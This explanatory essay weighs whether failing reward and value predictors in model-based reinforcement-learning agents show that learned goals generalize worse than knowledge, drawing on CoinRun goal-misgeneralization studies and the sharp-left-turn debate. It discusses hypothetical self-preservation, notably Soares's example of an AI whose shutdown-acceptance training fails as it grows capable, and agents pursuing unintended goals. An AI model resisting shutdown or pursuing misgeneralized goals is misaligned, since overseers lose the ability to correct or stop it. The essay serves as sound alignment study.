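# Do failing reward and value predictors show that learned goals generalize worse than world knowledge?

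## The learned parts of a model-based agent and the question they raise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns which actions to take from a numerical score called reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose what to do. One learned part predicts what happens next, another predicts the reward at that step, and a third estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. Researchers can measure the error of each part separately, so when the agent meets situations unlike its training, they can find out which part goes wrong and by how much.

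These measurements bear on a dispute in AI safety over the asymmetry thesis, the claim that an AI system's world knowledge and skill generalize further than the objectives it has learned. If the thesis holds, a system could stay competent in an unfamiliar setting while pursuing the wrong goal. An agent whose reward predictor fails while its predictor of events still works looks like a small, measurable instance of this. Whether it is one depends on what the parts learn and how one compares them.

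### States, rewards and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, a full description of the situation. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may be a learned function from states to actions or a search through possible futures.

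What the agent should maximize is reward over time, with later reward counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99. A final reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away is then worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent does better by getting there sooner. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy. The policy is part of the definition: the same state has one value for an agent that walks towards the prize and another for an agent that walks away from it.

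### Three parts and their training targets

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model of the environment traditionally has two components, one for state transitions and one for rewards. Many agents also estimate value. In the formulas below, the brackets hold the input, the whole left side is the output, and the right side is the target that training moves the output towards.

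- Dynamics model: D(s, a) ≈ s′
- Reward head: R(s, a) ≈ r
- Value head: V(s) ≈ r + γV(s′)

("Head" is the field's word for a small output network that reads from a larger shared one.)

The dynamics model has the simplest task. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and training compares that prediction with the state that actually followed. The reward head takes the same input, or in some agents only the state, and outputs a single number, which training compares with the reward the agent received. The value head predicts long-run return, but the agent usually has no complete return to train it on. Its target is instead the observed reward plus the value head's own discounted estimate for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. In Atari games, MuZero, the game-playing agent that Schrittwieser and colleagues built, adds up several observed rewards before using an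 estimate. The value head is therefore trained partly on its own earlier estimates, and any errors in them carry over into its training.

Most current agents receive images or sensor readings instead of true states, and a learned encoder compresses these inputs into a list of numbers called the hidden state. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent for simulated robot control whose dynamics model, reward head and value head all read this hidden state and are trained jointly with the encoder. The dynamics model therefore learns to predict the encoder's output for the next observation. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) uses a similar layout with an extra head that predicts whether the episode continues. Because the parts share an encoder, a change that disrupts the encoder can damage all of them at once. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require MuZero's hidden state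 to match the true state of the environment, as long as it supports good predictions of reward, value and policy.

### Distribution shift, and what it means to fail first

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets later. Some shifts change only appearances. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm above a light wooden table and tested it above a dark one, and trained a driving agent in clear weather and tested it in fog, rain and darkness. Other shifts change which things occur together. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, study shifts in which the transition rule stays the same but the test includes combinations of states and actions that are rare or missing in the training data. In their simplest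 case, the original task is to push a block to a target, and an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it in the training data. The test task is to avoid the block, which requires only familiar positions and movements in different combinations.

Errors in the reward head are evidence about how it generalizes only if the reward function has stayed the same. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) separates new layouts, where walls still block the way and coins still give reward, from new tasks, where the reward function itself has changed. On a new task, a reward head trained on the old function will be wrong however well it learned that function, so its errors don't show how well it generalizes.

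"Failing first" can refer to distance from the training situations rather than time within an episode. We can run a series of tests, each a little further from training than the last, measure each part's error on every test, and set a limit for each part beyond which it is no longer useful. The part that crosses its limit at the smaller shift has failed first. With only one test, we can compare how far each part's error has risen above its level in training. Both methods require choosing an error measure for each part, and that choice can affect the order.

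The agent's total reward cannot replace these measurements because it doesn't show which part failed. In the driving task of Jones and colleagues, the agent with an encoder trained from scratch lost 79% of its total reward under the weaker weather shift and 87% under the stronger one. The researchers did track the parts separately during training, when the reward loss settled within about 50,000 steps and the dynamics loss took roughly 150,000. Those figures show how quickly each part learned, but a part that learns quickly may still generalize badly.

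Jones and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which found that better reward prediction correlated with better performance outside the training distribution, while the quality of dynamics prediction had little correlation with performance inside it. These results are suggestive, but they concern different test conditions, so they cannot establish whether the reward predictor or the dynamics model fails first. The dynamics model may also fail first. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found agents that earned high reward although their dynamics models were inaccurate even a few steps ahead.

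### The coin at the right-hand wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was worth 10 and was always next to the right-hand wall, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

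Some agents picked up the coin by accident, which makes raw success rates misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%, and the small gap could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The failure also depends on the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level.

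Langosco and colleagues used a model-free agent, with a policy and a value head but no dynamics model or reward head. They found that the value head's output was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. So the value head went wrong, but there was no dynamics model to compare it with.

In a smaller, hypothetical version of the game, a model-based agent moves along a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. It starts on square 5 and moves one square left or right per step. In training, the coin is always on square 10, at the right-hand wall. Touching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. The agent wanders at random early in training, so it has stood on every square. At test time, the coin is on square 0.

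The dynamics model has learned that a step right from square 5 leads to square 6 and a step left from square 1 leads to square 0. Both predictions are still correct at test. The reward head has learned that a step right from square 9 earns a reward of 10, which fits two rules equally well. Either touching the coin is rewarded, or arriving at square 10 is. Suppose training has produced the second rule. At test the reward head then predicts 10 for the step into square 10, which earns nothing, and 0 for the step onto the coin, the only step that is rewarded. An agent that plans with this reward head and this accurate dynamics model walks straight to the right-hand wall.

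The value head is harder to score because its accuracy depends on which policy it is measured against. In training, its output on square 5 should approach 0.99⁴ × 10, or about 9.61, since the coin is five moves away and the first four moves give no reward. Suppose the output is the same at test. The agent will walk right and collect nothing, so the estimate is far too high for its actual policy, but it is correct for a policy that walks left to the coin.

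The dynamics model also has a gap in its training data. Arrival at square 10 always ended the episode, so the data contain no case of the agent standing at the right-hand wall with the game still running. If the dynamics model also has to predict when an episode ends, the data leave it unclear whether the coin or the place ends it, just as they do for the reward head. The shift is also more severe than the ones Nam and colleagues study, because they keep each individual factor within its training range, while here the coin's position takes a value that never occurred in training.

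### The inference in steps

Langosco and colleagues call their agents' behaviour goal misgeneralization, meaning that after a distribution shift an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that has a learned model for each, and plans with a transition model and a reward model. A better transition model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, it would also make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

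Neither paper argues that a failing reward predictor proves the asymmetry thesis. But someone who accepts the correspondence can get there in a few steps:

1. Under distribution shift, the reward head or the value head degrades before the dynamics model.
2. The reward head and the value head stand for the agent's goals.
3. The dynamics model stands for the agent's knowledge of the world.
4. The comparison is fair, so that a difference in error reflects a difference between goals and knowledge and nothing else.
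5. Therefore the agent's goals generalize worse than its knowledge.

Step 1 needs a way to rank errors of different kinds. TD-MPC2, for instance, scores its dynamics model by squared distance between hidden states and its two heads by cross-entropy, a measure of how much probability a prediction gave to the right answer. There is no obvious way to convert between the two scales.

Whether the reward and value heads represent goals, as step 2 claims, depends on how they affect the agent's choices. Langosco's agents had no reward head and still consistently went to the wrong place. Ngo and colleagues would count a reward model's contents as goals only where it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. The value head's forecast of future reward depends on both what will happen and what is rewarded, so one has to separate the two before attributing an error to the objective.

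Step 3 raises the question of what a dynamics model can learn from its training data. Nam and colleagues point out that if the agent almost always took the same action in a given state, a model can fit the data while ignoring the action and predicting what usually came next. Such a model has learned the habits of whoever produced the data but not what different actions would do.

Whether the comparison in step 4 is fair depends largely on the data. In the corridor, every move gives the dynamics model a new position to learn from, while a direct walk to the coin gives the reward head four rewards of zero and a single 10. A predictor of something unrelated to the task might do just as badly as the reward head if its training examples were equally scarce. The data also never separate the coin from the wall, and we need to examine how that affects each part before attributing the reward head's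 error to its being about goals.

Even if steps 1 to 4 hold for some agent, step 5 is a conclusion about that agent only. The asymmetry thesis covers AI systems in general, including language models, which usually have no separate dynamics model and reward head to compare. Some arguments for and against the thesis do not rely on reward heads.

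## Arguments that knowledge generalizes further than goals, and the contrary arguments

The general arguments for the asymmetry thesis are about training and intelligence, and their main example is human evolution. Proponents usually use "capabilities" to mean what a system knows and can do, and "alignment" to mean the match between its goals and the ones its designers intended. In these terms, the thesis is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, while opponents hold the reverse.

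The two sides often use "alignment" for different things. A system might be good at predicting which outcomes people would approve of, or which ones a reward function would score highly. It might also aim at those outcomes when it chooses what to do. Whatever it aims at, it may be a weak or a strong optimizer, meaning that it searches few or many possible plans for the ones that serve its goal best. A system can easily predict outcomes well without aiming at them. For example, someone who has studied biology can work out which choices would leave the most descendants and still use contraception. Scoring a reward head against actual rewards measures only prediction, so its relevance to each argument depends on which of these abilities the argument is about.

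### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

A much-quoted version of the thesis comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to be lethal. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, a review of the whole debate, quotes the passage at length. It has roughly four premises:

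1. Questions about what the environment is like, and about how to find out, have one right answer or a small family of right answers.
2. An agent with a false belief makes false predictions, and training adjusts the agent until its predictions improve. Training corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs in the same manner.
3. Goals have no single right answer. Many different goals are coherent, in the sense that an agent that had one of them and thought it over would keep it.
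4. Training does not penalize a goal that fits the reward in every training situation and departs from it elsewhere.

Yudkowsky expresses the second premise by saying that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. He therefore expects an agent's skills to generalize further than its alignment.

In the corridor with the coin at its right-hand wall, for example, an agent that believes a step right from square 5 leads to square 4 will find out it is wrong the first time it tries. But an agent that aims for the wall gets exactly the same rewards as one that aims for the coin. More training with the coin at the wall won't favor one goal over the other, except through any tendency of the network to learn the simpler one.

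The second premise needs a qualification, because experience corrects only the beliefs that it tests. No training example contradicts what the corridor agent expects to happen if it reaches the wall and the game continues. Training data therefore settle some beliefs and some goals and leave others open. Beliefs and goals differ if the agent keeps learning in the new situation, because its observations then contradict its false belief about the wall, but none of them counts against its goal of reaching the wall.

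In this argument, a reward head counts as a belief because it predicts a number that the environment will send. If that number still arrives at test time, the agent can check the prediction. A reward head that predicts 10 for the step onto square 10 and then receives 0 has a squared error of 100, and further training on such steps would remove the mistake. If the designers stop supplying rewards after training, the reward head gets no more corrections, while the dynamics model can still compare every prediction with the next observation. This asymmetry is real, but it arises because only the observations continue after training. A predictor of any other quantity that the designers recorded only during training would also get no more corrections, even if the quantity had nothing to do with goals.

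### Whether flaws correct themselves

Defenders of the thesis also argue that a capable agent corrects its own mistakes of skill but not its mistakes of value. Suppose an AI assistant habitually reads "4/5" as April 5, wherever the message comes from. It books a room for a British visitor, notices that the visitor's flight lands a month later, and realizes that it misread the date. The assistant corrects the mistake without help because the mistake interfered with something it was trying to do.

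Now suppose that training has also made the assistant like being thanked, alongside the concern for users' time that its designers intended. The assistant may notice this liking, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires, since it can't learn from a missed flight or double booking which desires the designers meant it to have. By default, it adjusts its desires to suit its other desires, and it could end up further from what the designers intended than when it started.

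This argument about having a goal has an exception. An assistant that wants, above all, to do what its designers want has a reason to correct its other desires. It can investigate what the designers want, so its mistakes about that are false beliefs that further evidence can correct. Defenders of the argument answer that the designers must first instil that desire precisely enough for it to override the others. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to instil that desire, and a reward head's error is poor evidence about that.

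A related argument is that instilling good values requires much more accurate training than instilling skills. Almost any demanding task makes a system more skilled, even if the labels contain errors or the environment has undiscovered bugs. But if the people who grade a model's answers prefer agreeable ones to honest ones, training favours agreeableness, and a model with exactly the intended values would score worse during training than one without them. This goes further than Yudkowsky's fourth premise, in which the intended goal and its rivals score equally well.

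But in that case the problem lies in the grades. A reward head could learn to predict them accurately, perhaps even in unfamiliar situations, and an agent that followed it would still behave badly. So if the argument is right, serious misalignment could occur without any reward-prediction error.

### The sharp left turn and the example of evolution

Soares (2022), in *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, expects that at some point a developer will have an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will fail to generalize along with its abilities. He calls this event a "sharp left turn". He has in mind an AI with intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack, but which doesn't necessarily rewrite itself.

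Soares explains the difference with the image of an attractor well, a hollow that balls roll into from many starting points. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so capable systems end up thinking in similar ways. But a system's goals are a "free parameter", and no comparable well draws them towards the goals its designers prefer. This part of the argument is close to Yudkowsky's.

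He adds that growing capability breaks existing alignment. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the operators state in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. OpenMind also trains the AI not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training survives the sharp left turn because it helps the AI think. The training to accept shutdown then fails, because an AI with almost any goal can better achieve it by staying switched on.

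That last step depends on how strongly the system optimizes. A weak planner might accept shutdown for years because it never finds a way to avoid it, while a stronger planner with the same goal might find one. Even careful measurements of the weak planner would then give little warning.

Soares accepts a version of this consequence. He does not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way about how hard alignment is, and he expects sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived. He names some things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. But if a model's success at predicting moral judgements is weak evidence about its goals, as his standard implies, an agent's failure to predict reward should be weak evidence too.

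His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced appetites for things like food and sex, which served reproduction well at the time. Humans later learned enough biology to pursue reproduction directly, but they kept the appetites and invented condoms. Their skills, however, extended to reaching the Moon, even though natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

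This is one case, and critics doubt that it resembles AI training. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that evolution worked indirectly, through a genome that shaped how brains learn, while engineers train the whole system directly. One commenter on Kumar's list of arguments, *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), would rather compare AI training with learning within a human lifetime. Another comment suggests that the feedback that matters is whatever the designers use to judge the AI, which need not be the reward signal.

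Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and proposes a different story. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa at that time, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people still have these drives, but they are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking hormonal birth control. The drives correspond to a reward function that programmers write.

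Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly satisfied, because humans have not died out and most people still want children. Byrnes replies that the story cannot settle this, because many different aims would have led Ev to the same design. If people someday replaced their DNA with another molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, depending on which aim she had. This is the same problem as with the coin and the wall, except that here the designer's goal is uncertain. Byrnes concludes only that what people ended up doing would have surprised Ev, and that AI programmers may be surprised in similar ways.

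The story also weakens the link between the asymmetry thesis and failing reward heads. Supporters of the thesis favour this example, yet reward prediction can work well in it. Someone who buys ice cream can predict quite accurately how much they will enjoy it, and so predict the innate reward, even in a world full of foods that Ev never tested. The failure is that the innate reward no longer serves Ev's purpose.

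### A planner with two learned models

Ngo and colleagues connect the thesis to separate learned parts of an agent. Their example is PlaNet, which generates many possible sequences of actions at each step. The dynamics model predicts where each sequence would lead, the reward head estimates the total reward along the way, and the agent refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. In such an agent, it's natural to treat the reward head as the goal and the dynamics model as the knowledge, although Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

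The corridor lets us put numbers on their point that a better dynamics model can make matters worse if the reward head is biased. The agent again starts on square 5, with the coin on square 0 and a reward head that still favours square 10. Suppose that at each step the dynamics model is right about which way a move leads with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that whenever it is wrong the agent moves the opposite way from the one it intended. The attempt is over when the agent reaches either end. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that it reaches the end it is aiming for is

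1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁵)

With p = 0.5, the agent cannot predict where its moves lead, and it reaches the coin by luck half the time. With p = 0.6 it reaches the coin in about 12% of attempts, and with p = 0.75 in about 0.4%. If the reward head had correctly predicted the reward at the coin, the same increases in p would have raised the success rate from 50% to about 88% and then to 99.6%. The biased reward head makes the same error at all three levels of knowledge, but the error lowers the success rate more as the agent's knowledge improves.

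This argument explains why the thesis would matter if it were true, but doesn't show that it is true. It starts from a reward head that is already biased and gives no reason why reward heads should go wrong more readily than dynamics models. One could equally well start from a good reward head and a bad dynamics model, and the agent would then pursue the right goal incompetently. Supporting the thesis requires a separate reason to expect a biased reward head, such as Yudkowsky's premises or a fact about the data.

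The agent in this example picks whichever plan its reward head scores highest, so a wrong reward prediction also gives it a wrong goal, at least until new rewards correct the prediction. Yudkowsky's argument is about goals that nothing corrects, so it applies to this agent only while the reward head receives no further training.

### The case for the opposite ranking

Byrnes names Beren Millidge and Pope as the main advocates of the opposite view. As he summarizes it, people usually find it much easier to decide what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes doesn't know how to build a super-plague, for example, but he has an opinion about building one. If an AI can learn preferences from people at all, it can learn preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can yet do.

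One of five arguments for this view is that reward models are small and easy to train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. People discuss their values so much in the texts that language models learn from that most of what the reward model needs is already in the large network. This is good evidence that human approval is easy to predict from what such a network has learned. It's weaker evidence that approval is easy to predict in unfamiliar situations, because a small reward model relies on the large network to represent those situations correctly. An agent might also predict human approval well without seeking it.

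According to the argument from caution, uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about the world. A system that isn't sure how good an outcome would be can assume it would be bad and usually lose little, whereas one that isn't sure how the world works has to explore, and guard against the right dangers, before it can achieve anything difficult. But caution helps only if the system can tell when it should be unsure. A reward head that has learned that square 10 gives a reward of 10 fits its training data perfectly, so nothing in the data indicates that it could be wrong. Designers could train several reward heads and have the agent stop whenever they disagree. This would work if some heads learned to predict reward at the coin and others at the wall, but if they all learned to predict it at the wall, they would agree and the agent would walk there without stopping.

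A more theoretical argument is that judging is easier than generating. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, and we can often recognize a good outcome that we couldn't have brought about. But this argument assumes that we already have the right standard for judging. A proof checker follows fixed rules, whereas an AI that learns its standard from examples may learn the wrong one. Judging a complicated plan may also require forecasting its results, which takes much of the same knowledge as making the plan.

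The strength of optimization also matters. Suppose one in every 10,000 candidate plans is a bad plan that a judge scores above every good one, and a planner draws candidates at random and picks the one with the highest score. With ten candidates, the planner picks a bad plan about 0.1% of the time. With 100,000, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases and very accurate by most measures. Optimists acknowledge this danger, especially when the planner is much more powerful than the reward model that scores its plans.

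The two remaining arguments are about people. The first is that adults seldom get into trouble by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. More often they don't know what they want, or they know and can't achieve it. The second is that young children have firm opinions about new situations long before they can do much about them. Both observations may be true, but they concern how well people judge by their own desires. A child who wants to stay up late isn't wrong about what he wants, even if his parents wish he wanted something else. The asymmetry thesis is about the parents' problem, so to assess it we would need to know how well children adopt the values that adults try to teach them, and how well those values last after the children leave home.

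### What each side compares

Advocates of the optimistic view also cite a conjecture that reward models usually generalize better than the policies trained with them. This conjecture compares a part that judges with a part that acts, while the inference from failing reward heads compares a part that judges with a part that predicts events. Both expectations could be correct. In the same new situation, a dynamics model might remain accurate, the reward head might be somewhat worse, and the policy might be worst of all. That ranking would support both the claim that judging is easier than acting and the first step of the inference from failing reward heads to the asymmetry thesis. So when one author writes that alignment generalizes further than capabilities and another writes the reverse, they may not disagree about any particular measurement.

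Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much the AI does on its own. He describes scientific progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on them. The loop works in any field because people can check ideas against experiments and what they already know. It also keeps producing new options, so whoever runs it keeps changing their own situation, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. An AI that ran the loop alone would keep finding out what is true and what works, but it could not learn from experiments whether a new option was good in its designers' sense.

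Byrnes says the optimists imagine people staying involved. When an AI and its users discover something, the users can decide what they think of it, and the AI can learn from their decision or ask before it acts. He thinks much of this optimism comes from the way people use today's models. He grants that close supervision would make a difference, since Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, but he is still mostly pessimistic. He agrees with the optimists that an AI reliably motivated to be obedient could keep that motivation in a wide range of situations, but he considers it an open question whether the motivation would be reliable enough to survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options.

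*How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI might have motives unlike any human's and still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. If today's models behave well outside their training because of a mix of alien drives, Carlsmith finds it plausible that more powerful ones could too. He compares them to image classifiers, which can be fooled by some doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. On this view, a learned objective can differ from the intended one without causing disaster, as long as the two agree wherever the AI has to act.

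Good behaviour in current models doesn't establish how far their alignment generalizes. In *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, evhub judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

Byrnes's distinction between supervised and autonomous AI has a counterpart in experiments on model-based agents. If researchers keep providing true rewards at test time and let the reward head learn from them, the agent resembles the supervised AI that optimists envision. If they freeze the reward head after training but let the dynamics model keep learning, they have assumed the pessimists' case in the experiment's design, and the dynamics model will probably stay more accurate than the reward head, whatever the reward head was trained to predict.

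## Why a reward predictor is not the agent's goal

A reward head learns by ordinary regression on the rewards the agent has received. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) train the reward head of their agent PlaNet on squared error, for which the best possible output is the average of the rewards that followed similar inputs. If a step earned 10 in three cases out of ten and nothing in the other seven, the best output is 3. This output is an estimate of reward, and producing it doesn't require wanting reward, just as a weather forecaster can predict a 30% chance of rain without wanting it to rain.

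Whether an agent seeks the reward it predicts depends on the rest of the program. Suppose a planner adds up the predicted reward along each route through the corridor and takes the route with the highest total, which leads to the coin. If a programmer changes one line so that the planner takes the route with the lowest total, the agent will avoid the coin, even though its reward head is as accurate as before. The head's output works like a belief about reward, and another part of the agent has to turn that belief into an aim. So the second step of the inference, which treats the reward head as the agent's goal, may hold for one design and fail for another.

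### How four designs use predicted reward

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways of using a learned model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model to choose its next action. In background planning, it runs the model during training to improve a policy, which then chooses the actions.

At each step, PlaNet refines candidate action sequences to find the one with the highest total predicted reward. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again from scratch. PlaNet has no policy network or value head, so it ranks plans solely by the reward head's predictions. If the reward head fails at test time, PlaNet's behaviour changes once the error changes which plan ranks highest.

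Reward beyond the planning horizon does not affect which plan a PlaNet agent chooses. Both ends of the corridor are five steps from square 5, so an agent that plans four steps ahead would give every plan a total predicted reward of zero, whichever rule its reward head had learned.

Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, learns a policy in place of the search. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, describe a cycle with three stages:

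1. The agent fits its dynamics model and reward head to recorded experience.
2. It imagines trajectories that start from recorded states. The policy picks the actions, the dynamics model predicts the states, the reward head supplies the rewards, and the value head estimates what would come later. Training adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns.
3. It acts in the real environment to collect more experience. It encodes what it has observed so far, and the policy outputs an action.

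The third stage does not use the reward head. The same is true of DreamerV3, the version that collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write that it samples actions from the policy "without lookahead planning". Murphy classifies all four versions of Dreamer as background planning.

A frozen Dreamer agent would act identically if someone replaced every output of its reward head with zero. The head's failure at test time can change behaviour only if the agent keeps training in the new setting and its policy learns from the mistaken rewards. An error in the world model's recurrent dynamics can alter even a frozen agent's next action, because the policy reads a state that those dynamics update at each step.

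DreamerV3 also has safeguards against bad reward predictions. A reward head with random initial weights can predict large rewards that don't exist, which delays learning, so Hafner and colleagues start its output weights at zero. They also train the value head partly on recorded rewards, to help in environments where reward is hard to predict.

MuZero and TD-MPC2 search at decision time, but they score a plan by more than its predicted rewards. In MuZero, a simulated path of l steps gets the score

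G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

where each r is a predicted reward and v is the value head's output for the last state. The search explores branches with high average scores and branches that the policy head recommends, and the agent then favours the action it has explored most. An error in the reward head can change that choice, but the value and policy heads can also outweigh it.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy head. Hamrick and colleagues trained several versions of MuZero on eight tasks and scored them on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. A version that used deep search to compute training targets but not to choose actions had a median score of 68.5%, compared with 46.7% for a version that looked just one step ahead. So much of the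 benefit of predicted rewards comes during training, even in an agent that can also use them when it acts.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go, chess and shogi without a reward loss. These games have no reward before the final result, and the value head learns to predict that result directly. MuZero still reached superhuman strength, so a trained reward head can't be what made it play to win.

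Hansen and colleagues' TD-MPC2 scores each candidate plan by its predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps plus the discounted value at the end. A learned policy supplies some of the candidates. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) describes the same arrangement in current TD-MPC methods.

Suppose such an agent starts on square 5 of the corridor with a horizon of three steps, and the coin has been moved to square 0. Its reward head has correctly learned that touching the coin gives reward, but its value head has learned only that squares further right are worth more. No three-step plan reaches either end, so every predicted reward is zero and the choice depends entirely on the value head's predictions. Three steps right score 0.99³ × 9.90, or 9.61, and three steps left score 0.99³ × 9.32, or 9.04, so the agent goes right. If it starts on square 3, the coin is within the horizon. Taking the coin scores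 0.99² × 10, or 9.80, against 9.41 for three steps right, so the agent goes left. The reward head is accurate in both cases, but whether the agent goes for the coin depends on where it starts.

Agents like the one in *EfficientTDMPC* train their reward and value heads mainly on states predicted by the dynamics model, and the planner also gives the heads predicted states. A bad reward estimate in a plan may therefore begin with a badly predicted state.

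A model-free agent has no reward head that could fail. Reward changes its policy during training, and afterwards the policy maps observations directly to actions. If the agent has a value head, it is often used only during training too. Such an agent can still go to the wrong place, as the CoinRun experiments show.

### What the CoinRun agents pursued

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. They also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The reward function was the same in every mixture, so the improvement came from the levels in which the coin was not at the wall.

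To allow for accidental pickups, the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had only encountered the coin at the wall missed it less often than expected from this baseline, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the policy with the value head, using levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value head's output was highest when the agent stood just to the left of that wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that steered by this output would have stopped there or come back after overshooting, but the agents carried on through the wall all 114 times they reached it. Apparently the policy had learned to go right, while the value head had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall.

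This is strong evidence against inferring an agent's goal from a component that predicts reward. The policy and the value head shared most of a network and learned from the same rewards, yet the policy led the agent somewhere other than the place the value head rated highest. The result applies most naturally to designs in which a learned policy alone chooses the actions, such as Dreamer, and less so to PlaNet, which has no separate policy that could conflict with its reward head.

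### Whether the agent could have pursued the coin

To call this a failure of goals, we need some way to tell it from a failure of skill. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function, or it was a "device" that followed a fixed rule from observations to actions. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when reward at test is low and, on average,

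p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

They checked this in a small grid world by computing the negative log-probability of a path under each explanation, where a lower value means a better explanation. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location scored 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored 72 and 69, which slightly favours the second explanation, the fixed rule.

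This definition doesn't ask whether the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues add that requirement in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. A model then misgeneralizes its goal if three things are true in the test setting:

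- Its capabilities include those that the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that it does well at that goal without further tuning.

The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally. If the first condition isn't met, Shah and colleagues call the result a failure of capability generalization.

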